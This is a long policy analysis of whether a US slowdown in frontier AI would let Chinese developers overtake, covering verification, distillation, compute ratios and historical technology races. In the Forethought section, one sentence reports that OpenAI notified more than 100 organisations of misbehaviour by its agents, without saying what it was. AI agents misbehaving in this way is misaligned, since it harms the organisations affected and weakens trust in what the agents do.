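Trade data can reveal large changes in chip supply. After Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. American companies that rent chips to Chinese ones, as Oracle does to Tencent, could also report a sudden change in use. But new US limits on renting may push more Chinese training into data centres inside China, where foreigners can see less.

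Power use is a poor guide to what a data centre is doing. A Chinese company that stopped training new models would still use its chips to answer customers' questions. It would be easier to confirm that China had switched its chips off than that it was using them only for permitted work.

Researchers have proposed ways to check. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips occasionally record snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep a history of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to see whether the results matched. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

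Mauricio Baker and co-authors describe a broader set of methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The six largely independent approaches use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers, so if one failed, another might still catch a violation. Baker and his co-authors think governments could eventually check large-scale development this way, but many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

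A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs so much compute. The four Chinese engineers who carried training data to Malaysia in 2025 had rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, the servers would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could do it in about a month, but it would use as much electricity as a small city. A secret project could spread its chips over many sites, though that would make training harder and involve more people who might talk.

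Smaller secret projects could still matter, because researchers could test new methods on a few thousand chips and be ready to use them in a large run later. China could also stop openly but keep its data centres, staff and saved models, which could let it restart within weeks.

A secret restart wouldn't immediately wipe out the American lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and have slowed to half speed because China stopped. If China then resumed at full speed and the American government took six months to notice, the lead would shrink to four months. To ease off, the government would need only confidence that it could discover a restart within several months and that its companies could speed up again, rather than certainty that China had stopped.

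That margin might not satisfy an official who thinks defeat would be final. Bessent has argued that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead. An official who agrees would see even a small chance of a hidden programme as a reason to keep going, and would want much stronger proof than someone who expected to be able to recover from second place.

Amodei thinks an agreement with China should either have strong verification or cover so little that cheating couldn't give either side a decisive military advantage. According to Kumari, the cooperation Amodei has in mind ranges from bans on certain dangerous uses and shared tests for severe risks to possible limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei considers a broad limit on the pace of AI much harder, because each side could gain so much by breaking it.

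### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

Neither of the two main American agreements on AI safety in late 2026 limits how fast companies can develop AI. Trump signed the first, a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

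On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is keeping its promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these commitments, none of which caps research or sets a waiting period between models. An auditor who found a serious problem might persuade a company to delay a model, but the company could refuse.

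A task force that Trump announced in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, handles the government's side of the accord. Its job includes ensuring that America continues to lead the world in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If an auditor recommended a long delay, the task force would face an awkward choice between accepting the delay and protecting that lead.

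The agreement with China came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. It set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither announcement mentions the pace of development. Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

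At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the next day that this had "nothing to do with competition". Xi had asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it.

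The dialogue could still make a later slowdown easier. If American and Chinese experts learn to test models in similar ways, they will have some of the skills needed to check a stronger agreement. The incident channel would help less, because a government that had secretly restarted its research would have no reason to report it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

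## Whether Chinese developers would slow if American ones did

If American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones might slow down even if they were as eager as before, because they would lose the stronger models they learn from. American laboratories depend less on Chinese ones, and if those stopped, they would lose a reason to hurry but almost nothing they need for their research. American officials who reject a slowdown usually assume, however, that Chinese companies would keep going at their present speed.

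In Richardson's equation, a rival's stop changes only how hard the other side tries, but in AI it also changes how much progress the same effort produces. Chinese companies have chips and talented researchers of their own, so they would still make progress if American companies stopped. Hindustan Times therefore goes too far in comparing China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. They think the size of today's gap matters less than the gap that would result if American companies slowed down.

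ChinaTalk calls the American-derived part "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. The term covers every way a follower saves effort by trailing a leader.

### Distillation

Distillation is the best-documented kind of drafting. A Chinese company collects an American model's answers to millions of questions and trains its own model on them, which costs much less than what American companies do. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, which involve a lot of trial and error. A company that distils the finished model benefits from the successful approaches without paying for the failed ones.

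Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The benefit of these messages to the firms is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's use of its R1 model to train smaller ones. This method reduced the compute needed for training by several orders of magnitude when models were judged on school competition mathematics, but only severalfold when they were judged on graduate-level science. The smallest model trained this way scored 34% on the science test, compared with R1's 72%.

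Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a company's compute go several times further across a broad range of skills, but not ten times. A follower still has to build its own training environments and do some reinforcement learning. Chan (2026) told Congress that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

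ByteDance is a rare example of a Chinese company giving up distillation. When Zhang Yiming banned it in July, he acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, according to Hindustan Times. ByteDance can survive falling behind because it earns money elsewhere, but a start-up that needs a competitive model to attract customers might not.

American companies are trying to stop competitors from distilling their models, which means training new models on their outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. ChinaTalk says that hiding the reasoning does little to protect programming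 skills, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A Chinese company can train a model to copy those actions, check the code by running it, and continue training with its own reinforcement learning.

If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies could keep distilling the models already on sale until they caught up, but would then have no better models to copy.

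### Methods, data, theft and chips

A follower also saves money by knowing what works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, several other laboratories built their own within months, in some cases with several times less compute. Knowing what works can also change a company's direction. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

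But Chinese companies also publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too. Epoch AI points out that a laboratory that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. If the leader stopped, the follower wouldn't lose ground during those months, but it would have to discover the next method itself.

Training materials also get cheaper over time. Leading companies pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks that a model practises on. Suppliers often sell the same products to more buyers at lower prices a few months later. In ChinaTalk's example, one of two identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth of the price, then spends the savings on something else. If American companies bought fewer new environments, suppliers would have less to resell,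 and Chinese companies would have to pay full price for new ones or make their own.

Theft could help a follower much more suddenly. If a spy copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, a Chinese company would have that model without training it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it overnight. The AI Futures Project thinks stolen weights and research secrets would still never close the gap completely, because the United States would have more compute for the next model. But if American companies had stopped building new models, one theft would be enough for China to catch up.

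Of the ways Chinese developers benefit from American work, access to American chips is the one an American slowdown would affect least. 80,000 Hours projects that about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Nvidia could keep making these chips even if American laboratories trained nothing new, and if those laboratories bought fewer, more would be available to rent. To limit Chinese access, the US government would have to restrict the chips separately.

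New US limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all foreign computing. Chan told Lin that blocking distillation would sooner affect Chinese companies' updates to existing models, while limits on computing would hurt the large training runs behind their flagship models.

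### How ChinaTalk reaches 13 to 14 months

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the advantage of following American developers.

Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models, but a weakness of this estimate is its use of public release dates. Anthropic's Mythos went to selected partners in April 2026, and one American think tank expects a Chinese equivalent in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be a gap of ten months.

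IFP estimates that compute alone should produce a gap of about 13 months, based on its 16-to-1 ratio. If effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year, it takes 12.8 months to grow 16-fold. But the result depends heavily on the ratio. The table shows the results for several published ratios, using the same growth rate and subtracting a present gap of six and a half months.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Left for drafting to explain |
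|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (IFP, top laboratories) | 12.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 9 to 1 (Parrack, whole countries) | 10.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 to 1 (AI Futures Project) | 7.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (Parrack, one laboratory each) | 5.8 months | None |

If the right comparison is between one leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart, compute accounts for nearly the whole gap, and the Chinese laboratory may gain very little from following the American one.

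Last, IFP uses the R1 experiments and other scarce evidence to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. This fits Epoch's "several-fold" figure, but the savings in the R1 experiments varied widely between tests. Adding 6.5 months to the present gap gives the total of 13 to 14 months. According to ChinaTalk, drafting is probably worth slightly more, because IFP's figure leaves out theft, cheaper training data and borrowed methods.

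The steps aren't fully consistent. If ChinaTalk is right to add two months for unreleased American models, the true gap is between eight and nine months, which leaves only four or five of IFP's 13 months for distillation to explain.

Even if the estimate is right, the gap wouldn't jump to 13 months as soon as American companies stopped. Suppose they all stopped developing new models today but kept selling their existing ones. Chinese companies could match those models in about six and a half months by drafting, instead of the 13 months they would need with only their own resources. They would then have no better model to follow, and might spend much of the next six months doing the research they had skipped. In this simplified case, China would need about 13 months to take the lead, twice as long as the present gap suggests. It could take less time, because Chinese companies could use their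 improved models to help with research, or more if they ran short of chips.

### Limits on American research compute

ChinaTalk considers two ways American companies might slow down. The first is a limit on research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At the growth rate used above, halving American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Chinese companies that still got a fourfold benefit from drafting would then be about three months behind.

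A freeze on American research compute would threaten the American lead more than a one-time cut. If American compute stayed at its present level while Chinese compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the 16-to-1 American advantage in IFP's analysis would disappear in 22 months. If Chinese developers also copied American advances, their models could catch up in about 11 months, or somewhat later, since there would be less to copy as the gap narrowed. Chip shortages will probably keep Chinese compute from growing that fast, but American companies would still eventually lose their lead if the limit never rose.

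Banning automated research could also slow AI companies more than halving their compute would. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had recently nearly doubled, and AI assistance probably explains most of that increase. If American companies alone gave up this help, Chinese companies could get similar help once their own models were good enough.

Most safety laws that American legislators have proposed would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that rules on testing, disclosure and whistleblowers would add 1–2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of roughly three days of progress.

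### Later American releases

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and would normally release it in March. A Chinese company that needs six and a half months to match it would do so in mid-September. If the American company waits another six months, its model comes out in September and the Chinese company matches it the following March. In practice, the Chinese company would be delayed by less than six months, because it could make some progress on its own.

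The American lead inside the laboratories would therefore stay about the same or grow. But it could appear to shrink to customers, who would be comparing new Chinese models with American ones that were already eight months old. Officials who judge the race by public rankings might then demand faster releases even while the real lead was growing. American companies would also lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

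Later releases would also make theft more valuable, because a company would have more unreleased models to steal.

### Forethought's case for slowing down

Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that the United States could slow its research without falling behind because its main advantage over China is compute, not a lead of a few months. With 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a leading American laboratory could match the counterpart's pace using less than a third of its compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory and increase its lead.

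He also values compute because it lets a country run more AI systems. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. If four American laboratories each matched it separately, the United States would still have 14 times as much left, a huge advantage if the models are about equally good. In a cyberattack, for example, the United States could run several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker.

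Parrack thinks developers might not even lose time by slowing down, because accidents also cause delays. He points out that OpenAI lost time in 2026 and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect their models from foreign spies.

One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. This is a serious problem for his figures, because four equal Chinese laboratories that pooled their compute would have more than an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them. The American national advantage would then help only if American companies could also work together, which competition law might prevent.

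Another objection is that export controls could fail while American companies were slowing down, and a slowdown that was acceptable under the controls would then become risky. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP projections, made before 2026, of how much compute each country would add that year. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government also allowed sales of better chips to China.

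The last objection is that the United States could lose its lead by accident, if officials underestimated Chinese progress or a limit slowed research more than they expected. The government could reduce this risk by starting with mild limits and loosening them if the gap narrowed. But if AI soon speeds up research dramatically, there may be little time to correct a mistake.

### What China wants from AI

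China's government may also have little desire to take the lead in frontier models, even if an American slowdown gave it the chance. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are competing in other areas, namely making AI efficient, getting people to use it and putting it into machines. Robotics is a priority in the latest Five-Year Plan and a main target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages even distillation partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

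A factory that uses AI to inspect car parts doesn't need the world's best model. If American progress stopped, China could keep putting existing models into factories, and would have no obvious reason to speed up or slow down.

Beijing has also put self-reliance ahead of speed. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. A government determined to have the most capable model as soon as possible would probably have told them to buy all they could. China's work on chips would continue during an American slowdown, because China is responding to export controls and not to the pace of American research.

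The Chinese government has slowed its own companies before. In 2023, while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, companies held back models for three to six months, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk. Beijing delayed them mainly to control political content, even though they were far behind American companies. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control "always", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, though a speech is weaker evidence than an actual delay.

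China's armed forces want AI for defence and attack, and would still want better AI if American laboratories stopped. The Jamestown Foundation describes research linked to them on hiding the signs that a model was distilled. However, drones and targeting systems may not need a frontier model.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it only imitated. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Without state help, they would struggle to pay for the trial and error that American companies now do for them. The state might provide that help, since Epoch AI sees signs in the Five-Year Plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in AGI.

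### How China answered the pacing proposal

After Amodei published his proposal in September 2026, China's government and state media rejected it. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would damage efforts to govern AI. China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted Chinese experts who thought American executives and officials both wanted to contain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, argued that American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved. He predicted that none would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

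The charge of containment has some basis, because Amodei also meant his plan to widen the American lead. Chinese leaders could hardly welcome a plan that would hold their companies back more than American ones.

Chinese officials could react this way and still take the dangers of AI seriously. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on those dangers during the same weeks. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that China's progress is the problem. We also can't tell from the officials' reaction what China would do if American companies slowed down first and asked for nothing in return, because they were answering a proposal that Ma, at least, didn't believe anyone would carry out.

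### Whether China would try to take the lead

Others believe China follows only because it can't lead, and would use an American slowdown to get ahead. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) describes China as a "fast-following adversary" that wants to overtake the United States by 2030. According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

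The 2030 goal is real, but a country could become the most influential AI power by supplying cheap models and robots to the rest of the world. Qian also warns against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year. A few months earlier, he had said the gap with the United States might be widening.

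Anthropic, which supports a large American lead, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Only the talent is homegrown, so if Anthropic is right, Chinese companies would find it much harder to pass American ones than to follow them.

Pulling ahead would be harder for Chinese companies than catching up, but they could still do it, especially if American companies stopped for years. Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later, and a Chinese company that had matched the last American models would need only one important discovery of its own to take the lead. Beijing has accepted second place while first place was out of reach, but it might be willing to spend much more once Chinese companies had caught up and American ones had stopped.

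## Comparison with programmes that had no civilian market

Neither the United States nor China has stopped developing frontier AI, so nobody has seen how the other would respond. But in some earlier technology races, one side stopped or fell behind, and there are records of what the other side spent and built afterwards.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, each had a government as its only customer. Government AI research in the 1980s, when Washington feared competition from Japanese computers, nearly did too. Chips were part of the same rivalry with Japan, but businesses and consumers bought most of them. The cases can be compared by who paid, what happened to the rival, and what then happened to spending and technical progress.

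None of these cases quite fits the expectation that a government paying for a programme only to beat a rival will stop paying once the rival drops out.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's effort ended

The United States started work on an atomic bomb because refugee scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The US government paid for nearly all of the work. Preston (2016) puts the cost at $2 billion and the workforce at more than 150,000 people.

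Fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans were ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did. His warning also supported his case for expanding his own research. At about that time, the American project began its greatest expansion, moving from research to production, while German officials were giving up on a bomb because they thought it would take too much effort.

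Allied officials took more than two years to become sure of this:

| Date | What Allied officials concluded about Germany |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence decided that the German programme was going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought a German weapon unlikely but wouldn't rule it out |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen that the country "had been in a serious race", in the past tense |
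| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search of captured German sites, found that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon |
| Spring 1945 | Allied troops seized the remaining German scientists and materials, which settled Groves's doubts |

Groves's caution was partly reasonable, because failing to find a secret programme doesn't prove there isn't one. But as Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out, the uncertainty was also convenient for him, because the possibility of a German bomb was so frightening that it could justify almost anything.

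The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls that by late 1944 "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve that year, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes him as the only scientist at the laboratory to leave.

Rotblat later asked why his colleagues had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists left it to someone else to decide how to use their work.

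The government had its own reasons to continue, most obviously Japan. Makhijani notes that officials had already suggested the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as a target, but had discussed using the bomb against Germany only vaguely. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser to President Roosevelt, warned that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project spent $2 billion and failed.

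The Manhattan Project didn't slow down when Germany's atomic bomb effort ended. Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

The pace did fall after Japan also surrendered. Many scientists went back to their universities, and the army closed some of its uranium plants. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in a 1982 study that the United States had only nine atomic weapons in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 by July 1948. Technical problems held back production in the early years, so the slow start wasn't purely a choice. But production recovered more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test, as Washington responded to the Soviet Union as an enemy after relations had collapsed.

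### Apollo's budget before and after the landing

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. In a recorded meeting the next year, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the country shouldn't be spending so much except to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, "because I'm not that interested in space". The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* estimates that the United States spent the equivalent of $338 billion on its lunar programme over 13 years.

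NASA's budget peaked four years before the Moon landing. If competition with the Soviet Union had determined how much NASA received, its budget should have stayed high until one side won or gave up. The table uses figures from two NASA histories, *Where No Man Has Gone Before* and *Moonport*. Fiscal years then began in July of the previous calendar year, so the landing in July 1969 fell at the start of fiscal 1970.

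| Fiscal year | NASA budget | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $5.25 billion | Appropriation, the peak |
| 1966 | $5.18 billion | Appropriation |
| 1967 | $4.97 billion | Appropriation |
| 1968 | About $4.58 billion | Request of $5.1 billion, less a $517 million cut by Congress |
| 1970 | $3.83 billion | President Nixon's request, April 1969 |
| 1971 | $3.3 billion | Budget after the landing |

NASA's budget fell by $1.95 billion between 1965 and 1971. Nearly three-quarters of that drop was already reflected in Nixon's budget request three months before the first Moon landing.

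Part of the decline was normal for a large engineering project. Charles Schultze, President Johnson's budget director, told The Space Review that spending fell because NASA had already ordered and built the big equipment. The war in Vietnam and Johnson's social programmes also competed for money. Politicians protected the landing and cut what was meant to follow it. In fiscal 1967, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, Apollo kept almost all its funding while its planned successor lost money.

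The successor's troubles were obvious well before the landing. An April 1968 newspaper report, *American Space Programme Diminishes*, described engineers losing their jobs and predicted that NASA might soon have five or six Saturn V rockets and no missions for them. On 1 August 1968, Webb refused to pay for parts for any Saturn V beyond the 15 on order. NASA's *50 Years Ago* notes that this effectively shut down the assembly line before any astronaut had flown on the rocket.

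NASA had planned ten Moon landings. On 4 January 1970 its administrator, Thomas Paine, cancelled Apollo 20 so that its rocket could launch a space station, later named Skylab. Spending on Apollo fell by nearly half in the next budget, to less than $1 billion, and in September NASA cancelled two more missions. Apollo 17 made the sixth and last landing in December 1972. NASA's next budget proposal explained in one sentence that Apollo required no more money because it had achieved its planned objectives.

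The Soviet Union was still trying to reach the Moon when these cuts began. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed in two test launches in 1969, and the Soviet government didn't abandon it until 1974. The early American cuts therefore can't have been a response to victory or to a rival that had stopped. Winning probably did make it harder to argue for restoring the money, though. There were no private customers to replace the government, and no astronaut has landed on the Moon since Apollo.

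### Japan's Fifth Generation and the US Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason logically. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and says the project employed around 100 young engineers.

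The team was small, but it alarmed Washington. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to create "machine intelligence technology" for defence. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

In *Strategic Computing*, their history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) found that Japan's project worried some members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did. They write that for computer researchers, Japan's project was "both a threat and a lever" for getting more government money. DARPA's director had insisted on the military applications because he thought Congress wouldn't fund general research into machine intelligence.

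The government was almost the only buyer. DARPA provided most of the support for American AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A few companies sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but this market was much too small to fund the field.

Strategic Computing never received as much as its planners wanted:

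| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million, the highest of any year |

Japan's project was running normally during these years, so the shortfall had other causes. In 1985 the Pentagon moved some of the research to President Reagan's missile defence programme. That December, Reagan signed a law that forced automatic spending cuts to reduce the deficit. He exempted missile defence, which left less for everything else. DARPA's leaders then cut the computing budget further to pay for weapons projects they preferred.

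The research itself was also disappointing. Expert systems worked on narrow tasks, but DARPA's contractors couldn't combine them into one general system. Computer vision improved too slowly for the self-driving vehicle, which DARPA cancelled. Speech recognition did well and had commercial uses, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found companies to support their work when the programme's money ran out.

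Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in June 1992 and gave the results away. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a disastrous failure because hardly anyone in Japan or abroad wanted the machines. The outside experts who evaluated the project judged it more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its use of logic to design hardware and software together and the gains it had shown from parallel processing. Watkins, summarising a New York Times report, says the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

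The Japanese government kept funding advanced computing after the Fifth Generation project ended. Hwang (1992), in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, reports that organisers of a ten-year successor, Real World Computing, had met two weeks before the closing conference. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, was struck by how similar the two projects' plans were.

Strategic Computing had been in decline for years when it ended on 30 June 1993, 13 months after that conference, so the timing does not show that DARPA relaxed once Japan had failed. DARPA published its last annual report on the programme in 1988, then shifted its attention from machine intelligence to very fast computers. A new programme involving several agencies, High Performance Computing, covered these machines and took over much of Strategic Computing's work. The White House requested $638 million for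 it in fiscal 1992, $149 million more than the year before.

The US government was spending more on advanced computing as Japan's project ended. Roland and Shiman blame Strategic Computing's failure mainly on the difficulty of making its parts work together. They also conclude that the American lead over Japan in AI grew during Strategic Computing, which suggests that a larger lead didn't persuade the government to spend less on computers. Japan may still have influenced the new programme, because American officials had worried about Japanese supercomputers since 1983.

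### American chips after Japan fell behind

US federal agencies bought most of the earliest chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*, but by the 1980s chipmakers sold mainly to businesses and consumers. Japanese companies took the lead in world chip sales in 1986.

Fourteen American companies and the Defense Department responded the next year by founding Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected it to spend about $200 million a year, half from the companies and half from government.

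American companies regained the lead in 1992. SEMATECH (1997), the consortium's final report to the Pentagon, credits member companies' innovation for most of the recovery in chip sales and the consortium's own work for the recovery of American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. The consortium had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* gives other reasons for Japan's decline, including new competitors in South Korea and Taiwan and a trade agreement with the United States that regulated prices and opened the Japanese market. Japan had fallen behind but hadn't stopped. In 1995 its companies still had 42.9% of world sales of chip-making equipment, compared with 49.7% for American companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

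Sematech acknowledges in its final report that it could have declared victory in 1992 and closed. Instead, its board changed its mission from giving American companies the means to lead the world in manufacturing, the aim set in 1987, to keeping the United States "number one" in 1993. *Dram Scam*, a critical article published in Reason in February 1992, had already noted that Sematech wanted its federal funding extended.

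But in July 1994 the board voted to continue without federal money. The last $50 million came in fiscal 1996, by which time the government had paid $848 million and the member companies $863 million. The Semiconductor Technology Council (1996), which advised the Defense Department, recognised that the industry had "turned itself around" but still said that research funding "must be increased".

Private spending rose as federal support for Sematech ended. American chipmakers built or announced four factories in 1992 and planned to build 14 in 1997, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Intel's annual reports show that its spending on plants and equipment rose from $1.2 billion in 1992 to $4.5 billion in 1997. The government's contribution to Sematech averaged about $94 million a year over nine years, or 2% of what Intel alone invested in 1997.

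New generations of chips also arrived faster. Chipmakers name a generation after the size of its smallest features, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Sematech had planned to develop manufacturing methods for 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 microns in 1989, 1991 and 1993, according to *A Report to Congress* by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH. Methods took longer to reach mass production. Intel introduced 0.35-micron processors in 1995, followed by 0.25 microns in 1997, 0.18 in 1999 and 0.13 in 2001. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (2001), the economist Dale Jorgenson wrote that the industry went from a new generation every three years to one every two in 1995.

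Japan's decline probably didn't cause the acceleration. People were buying personal computers and connecting them to the internet, so chipmakers had more customers to compete for. Japan had also been strongest in memory chips, whereas Intel made most of its money from processors and competed mainly with AMD, so Intel's main market didn't lose a Japanese competitor when Japanese companies fell behind Intel in world rankings. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan was the main reason American chipmakers were hurrying.

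### Who can end a programme

A single buyer can end a programme quickly because nobody else has to agree. Webb closed the Saturn V assembly line by refusing to buy more parts, and Paine cancelled a Moon landing with one announcement. No chip executive had comparable power. If Intel had stopped making new processors in 1994, its customers would have bought AMD's.

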